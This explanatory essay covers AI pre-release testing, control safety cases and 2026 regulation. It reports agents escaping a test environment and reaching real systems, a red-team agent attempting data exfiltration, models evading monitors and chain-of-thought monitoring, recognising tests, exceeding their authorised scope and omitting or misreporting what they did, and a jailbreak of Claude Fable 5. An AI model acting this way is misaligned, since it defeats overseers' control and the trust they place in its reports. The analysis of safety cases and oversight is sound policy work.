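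Some failures are so rare that an ordinary test is likely to miss them. After OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026, Anthropic searched its records. In 141,006 runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. At that rate, a tester who ran 10,000 trials would have an 81 per cent chance of seeing no such incident.

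Large numbers of agents can also affect one another, which breaks the assumption that trials are independent. The July incident involved hundreds of agents acting together, so testing them one at a time might have revealed nothing. OpenAI has since started developing tests of how agents find and influence each other. It acknowledges that the tests don't yet cover agents working for the same user in the same coding system, although its staff have seen such agents communicate.

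### Safety cases

Test results can also serve as evidence in a safety case. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, working with AISI, published a worked example in January 2025, *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. It concerns an AI agent used inside the company that built it, and the danger that the agent might smuggle out data. With some invented figures, a case of this kind might run as follows:

- **Claim:** over the next six months, the agent is very unlikely to get confidential data out of the company.
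- **Argument:** a red team, whose job is to attack the system, built a version of the agent that tried as hard as it could to steal data, and the company's controls stopped it. The ordinary agent is no better at stealing, and the controls work as well in daily use as they did in the test.
- **Evidence:** the red team's agent made 1,000 attempts and none succeeded, so the success rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. Logs show that the same controls are running in the real system.

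If the ordinary agent made ten attempts in six months, the chance that any succeeded would be at most about 3 per cent. The case rests on the assumption that the agent is ill-intentioned, so nobody has to know its actual intentions. This avoids much of the trouble with test awareness.

An inspector can also see which step of the argument to challenge. The 1,000 clean attempts are weak evidence if the red team lacked imagination, or if the agent can steal data in ways the team never got it to reveal. This weakness grows as models improve, and the argument fails completely for a system that is better than the red team at finding ways out, which is the kind Russell worries about most.

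In May 2025, Buhl, Pfau and other AISI researchers sketched a different safety case for more capable systems in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They proposed training an AI by having it argue against another AI in front of a judge. The case depends on four claims: that the system has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the system stays honest after release, and that its job can tolerate some errors. They offered the sketch as a guide to further research, not as proof that any existing system is safe.

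AI companies have begun to write similar documents. Google DeepMind's safety policy of September 2025 calls for safety-case reviews before it releases models that reach certain capability levels, and before some large internal uses. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion. An outside review of the argument improves on a table of scores, but "very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, both far above Russell's limit.

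By August 2026 Anthropic was using such a document to decide whether to pause its most capable models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company said a pause would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI had just reached a different conclusion about its own models.

### The slowdown of August 2026

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under its framework, this meant slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also voluntarily told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)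 noted that this may have been the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

The July incident had given OpenAI reason to doubt its own security, because it exposed weaknesses in how the company contained models during training and testing. Astra took no part in the incident. OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in it, according to Fortune (2026).

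OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some of its model work. Sam Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He told a journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

During the slowdown, OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of Astra, isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task. Astra also had to pass a set of alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. These controls increased the computing needed during development by about 20 per cent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

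On 28 August OpenAI restarted one large training run, while some smaller ones remained paused. It released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and to paying customers over the following days.

Astra still met the Critical threshold when it went on sale. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model because it judged that better alignment and stronger safeguards outweighed these problems. That judgment may have been right, but OpenAI did not need any outside body to agree with it before the release.

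### The scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, because internal tests had shown that it did not meet safety standards, as CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports.

Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it properly reported what it had done. The two failures make each other worse. A user can restore wrongly deleted files if the agent reports the deletion, but otherwise may not find out until the backup is gone too.

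Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that this is hard to fix because the company must balance "staying within scope" against "avoiding laziness" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Customers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are safeguards meant to stop it. Training a model to persist may also teach it to get around those safeguards.

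OpenAI held off on releasing a new model that "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI described the model's failures relative to the old model, which had done better. Russell wants a fixed limit on risk. If each model only has to match the last, the risk can still rise, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same rate of misbehaviour.

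The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra didn't delay OpenAI's releases for long. On 26 October, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The omissions also resemble one of the faults that had prevented the release of 6.1 Astra. They may have been much milder, but customers have to trust OpenAI's judgement about when an omission becomes unacceptable deception.

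### What the two decisions show about voluntary restraint

OpenAI made a sacrifice both times, slowing its research in August while preparing for an expected sale of shares and cancelling a flagship model just before its main developer event. So a company will sometimes act on bad test results even when no regulator forces it to. OpenAI may also have had selfish reasons. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause.

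But OpenAI set the thresholds, ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards and decided when to resume. In August it was also rewriting the framework that had required the slowdown. Most of that framework dated from 2023, and dangers that were hypothetical then had since become real, so there were good reasons to revise it. But competitors also put constant pressure on a company to revise its own rules for bad reasons.

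Anthropic had already weakened a similar promise in February 2026, when it withdrew its commitment to pause training models that it could not control. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. By late November, Anthropic was delaying a training run while OpenAI was releasing new models, roughly the reverse of their earlier positions.

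Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a possible guide for the future. In her view, pacing AI development means that companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Freedman said the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company.

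Even a company that fully intends to stop an unsafe release is limited by how hard it is to verify that a model is safe. OpenAI could scrap GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misbehaved where testers could see it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. If a later model behaved badly only when it believed nobody was checking, it could pass the same testing.

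## What governments require before a model is released

No law required OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra or to get official approval before customers could use GPT-6.2. Russell wants a law that requires developers to show a regulator, before release, that the risk is below a fixed limit, and that lets the regulator refuse approval. Several governments already require parts of this. China comes closest to requiring approval, though mainly to control what chatbots say, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in December would require approval for the most advanced models.

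### One release under three laws

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot on 1 April. In the company's own tests, people trying to misuse the chatbot got useful help with making a nerve agent in 2 of 1,000 attempts.

Under a duty to report, the company still decides whether to release a model. It publishes a description of the model and its tests, then puts the model on sale. If someone later uses it to hurt people, the company must tell the authorities within a set number of days. Such a law restrains companies mostly through embarrassment and lawsuits, though it also gives officials the information they would need to write a stricter one.

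Under a duty to assess, the company must look for this danger and try to reduce it. It might add a filter, repeat the tests and write down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable. A regulator can fine the company if it thinks the work was careless, but by then people are already using the chatbot.

If the law requires approval, the company sends its evidence to a regulator and waits for a decision. The regulator may refuse because someone who makes 500 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting help at least once. If the regulator is still unsure on 1 April, the company can't release the chatbot. Approval therefore makes the company bear the consequences of uncertainty, as Russell wants, while the other two duties leave the public to bear them.

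### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. It must also attack the model to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, guard the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

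A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, and promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could follow the code with a limit thousands of times looser than Russell's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, which the Act allows as long as a company meets its duties some other way.

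The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to find a reason first, and the company can sell the model in the meantime. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

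EU law comes closer to Russell's demand when AI has a sensitive use, such as hiring or lending. The seller must complete a formal assessment before putting the system on the market. For most of these uses the seller does the assessment itself, but outside bodies check some products, including many medical devices. This requirement resembles Khlaaf's idea of approving uses instead of models. Companies found this part of the Act the most burdensome, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay doesn't affect the duties on frontier models.

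### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he didn't think this was the right bill.

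Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and contains no such prohibition. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't comply, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's hourly revenue.

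California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break a promise in its published framework. OpenAI was keeping such a promise when it slowed work on Astra in August. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so California can enforce a promise only while it remains in the framework.

SB 53 also covers some dangers that arise before release. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. An early federal draft left such deception out of its definition of a safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

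New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten law drops the prohibition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most cases in California.

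The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that state bills were moving away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in America and abroad, on making companies write and publish safety frameworks. Legislators could agree on this because a state doesn't need to know what a safe model looks like to require a company to publish its plans, and the companies were mostly publishing them already.

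### China

Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although this is formally a filing rather than a licence, in practice officials try out the service and ask for changes, and the company can't launch until they accept the filing. Chinese officials can therefore refuse a release in advance, which neither the Commission nor any American state can do.

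A national standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy.

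These limits are loose by Russell's standard. The hypothetical chatbot that helped with a nerve agent in 2 of 1,000 attempts would pass easily if its answers on politics were acceptable. The rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, however capable they are.

China's experience shows that requiring approval before launch needn't stop an industry. Its regulator has accepted hundreds of services, and Chinese companies still make the best open-weight models in the world. But many Chinese models can pass the current limit, so it's unclear whether an industry would do as well under one strict enough to satisfy Russell.

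### The voluntary American review

The US government has no general power to approve models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. The order gives the agencies up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The National Security Agency and two other bodies were to build a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers.

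Participation in the cyber reviews is optional, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that companies don't need the government's approval to release a model. A company could therefore release a model even if the government had found it alarmingly good at hacking into power stations.

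The review's purpose is also different from Russell's. CIO Dive describes it as a way to help agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure prepare for what new models can do. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs water plants, 30 days gives the plants' operators some time to fix them. This purpose is closer to the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend than to a test of whether the model is safe.

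### The June order against Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the same government showed that it could take a model off the market. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5, launched three days earlier, and its sister model, Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

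Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which were American.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws, and it said that other public models could find them too. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

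Anthropic meant this as a criticism of the standard, though Russell has said he would accept such a result. His objection to the order would be that it came after the release. Anthropic says it worked with the US and British governments before the launch, and that testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. If the jailbreak was serious, it should have been found then.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let some users back onto Mythos 5, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that these users were a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Within days Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government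 on protocols for these models and future ones. He said the department could reimpose the controls. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people.

For less than three weeks, an American company had to satisfy an official before it could sell a model. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell wants, but left out the rest of his proposal. Nobody published a limit that the models had exceeded or explained how they later met it. Outsiders can't tell whether Fable became safer in June or Anthropic just became more cooperative. Other developers learned that the government might act against them, but not what they should build differently.

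### The September accord

The White House returned to voluntary measures on 29 September, when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

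A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, began work in October. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it agreed deadlines with them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

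The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start before the companies have settled the standards, which each company writes for itself. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but accounting rules define what counts as a profit. An AI auditor will have no comparable rules, so it can at most establish whether a company did what it said it would do.

### The bills before Congress

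Congress has been moving towards stronger rules, at least on paper. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It alarmed people who favour state regulation because, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A start-up that had raised billions but had nothing to sell yet could have built a frontier model without being covered.

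Seven weeks later, the part on frontier models became a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. As introduced, the bill would have let the federal government suspend a model's development as well as its release. It would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version.

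Two stronger proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026). Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

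Anthropic had been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published in October. It gives the government a much harder task, as the last row shows:

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What would keep it off the market |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government finds it dangerous, though no federal safety standard is binding |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer lacks the government's approval |
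| SAFE AI Act | Government staff working inside the company | It fails the government's standards, or the commerce secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | The government shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Russell has been asking for since 2023, because it keeps a model off the market if nobody knows whether the model is safe. Anthropic's draft would probably allow such a model to be sold. If a regulator believed that a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within a year, the risk would be a million times Russell's limit, but a judge could reasonably find that it wasn't an imminent catastrophe.

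The draft is easier to understand after what happened to Anthropic in June. Anthropic said that month that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Going to court would make officials explain their decisions. A law could do the same by requiring the regulator to publish its criteria and letting the company appeal a refusal, while still leaving the burden of proof on the company.

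Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it goes further than the MONITOR Act on dangers inside the company. The government would test models before a company used them internally, and could limit how fast their capabilities grow. It could in effect forbid fully automated research. Developers would also be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed outsiders. But most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would begin in July 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

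Hashim and colleagues also say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The June order and the September accord don't support this, since neither requires approval before release. The claim makes sense if companies now clear their models with officials informally because they saw what happened to Fable. That could be true, but such an informal veto would have no published standard, and a later president could stop using it.

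None of these bills is close to becoming law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft, from Senate negotiators, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, apparently the same one, was still a long way from a deal in October. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the stronger bills, but Trump could still veto them.

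### What approval would take

A regulator needs people who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that already tests models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

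Testing frontier models needn't take many people. The institute counts roughly five frontier companies and thinks the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors could. If each company released six models a year, and a team of ten could review ten models a year, three teams would be enough. Hiring those 30 people would be the hard part, because the companies want the same people and can pay them far more. This estimate also applies only if the rule is limited to frontier models. If the rule covered every firm that sells an AI product, as Russell's would, there might be 10,000 applications a year, and reviewing them at the same rate would take 10,000 people.

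The reviewers would also need more access than a customer gets. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make one, so they would need a version without the refusals. They would also need to see its chain of thought and records of what it did when the company's staff used it. Otherwise the regulator would depend on the company's summary, as the FAA depended on Boeing's. Sending copies of the model to a government office would create another place to steal it from, which is a good reason to have the reviewers work inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act would.

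### Deadlines and updates

What happens when a regulator misses a deadline matters more than the deadline itself. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may then go ahead unless officials have intervened. A drug company must keep waiting if the regulator's decision is late. Russell's principle requires the drug rule, because under the merger rule a company could release a model that hadn't been shown safe if the regulator was too busy to act in time.

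A 30-day review would be a great improvement on the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 within 75 days, and three full reviews in a row would have taken 90. A regulator would have to review several models at once or exempt some changes from full review.

The size of a change to a model is a poor measure of its danger. Giving a model control of a browser and a bank account can be more dangerous than retraining every parameter to improve its French, even though it changes no parameters. A sensible rule would require a new review when a model gains an ability, a tool or a kind of user that the last review didn't consider.

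The American medicines regulator lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the regulator accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. An AI developer could submit a similar plan for routine updates, to the extent that it can predict what retraining will change.

### Open models

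A regulator should test an open-weight model after removing its safeguards, and perhaps after training it further on dangerous material, because users can make the same changes.

Export controls like those on Fable would do little to restrict an open model after its release, because American export rules generally don't cover software that is already public. An American regulator also couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing an open model in China. The regulator could forbid American companies to host the model or build products on it, which would keep it out of most offices, but anyone who wanted to use it for a crime could still download it.
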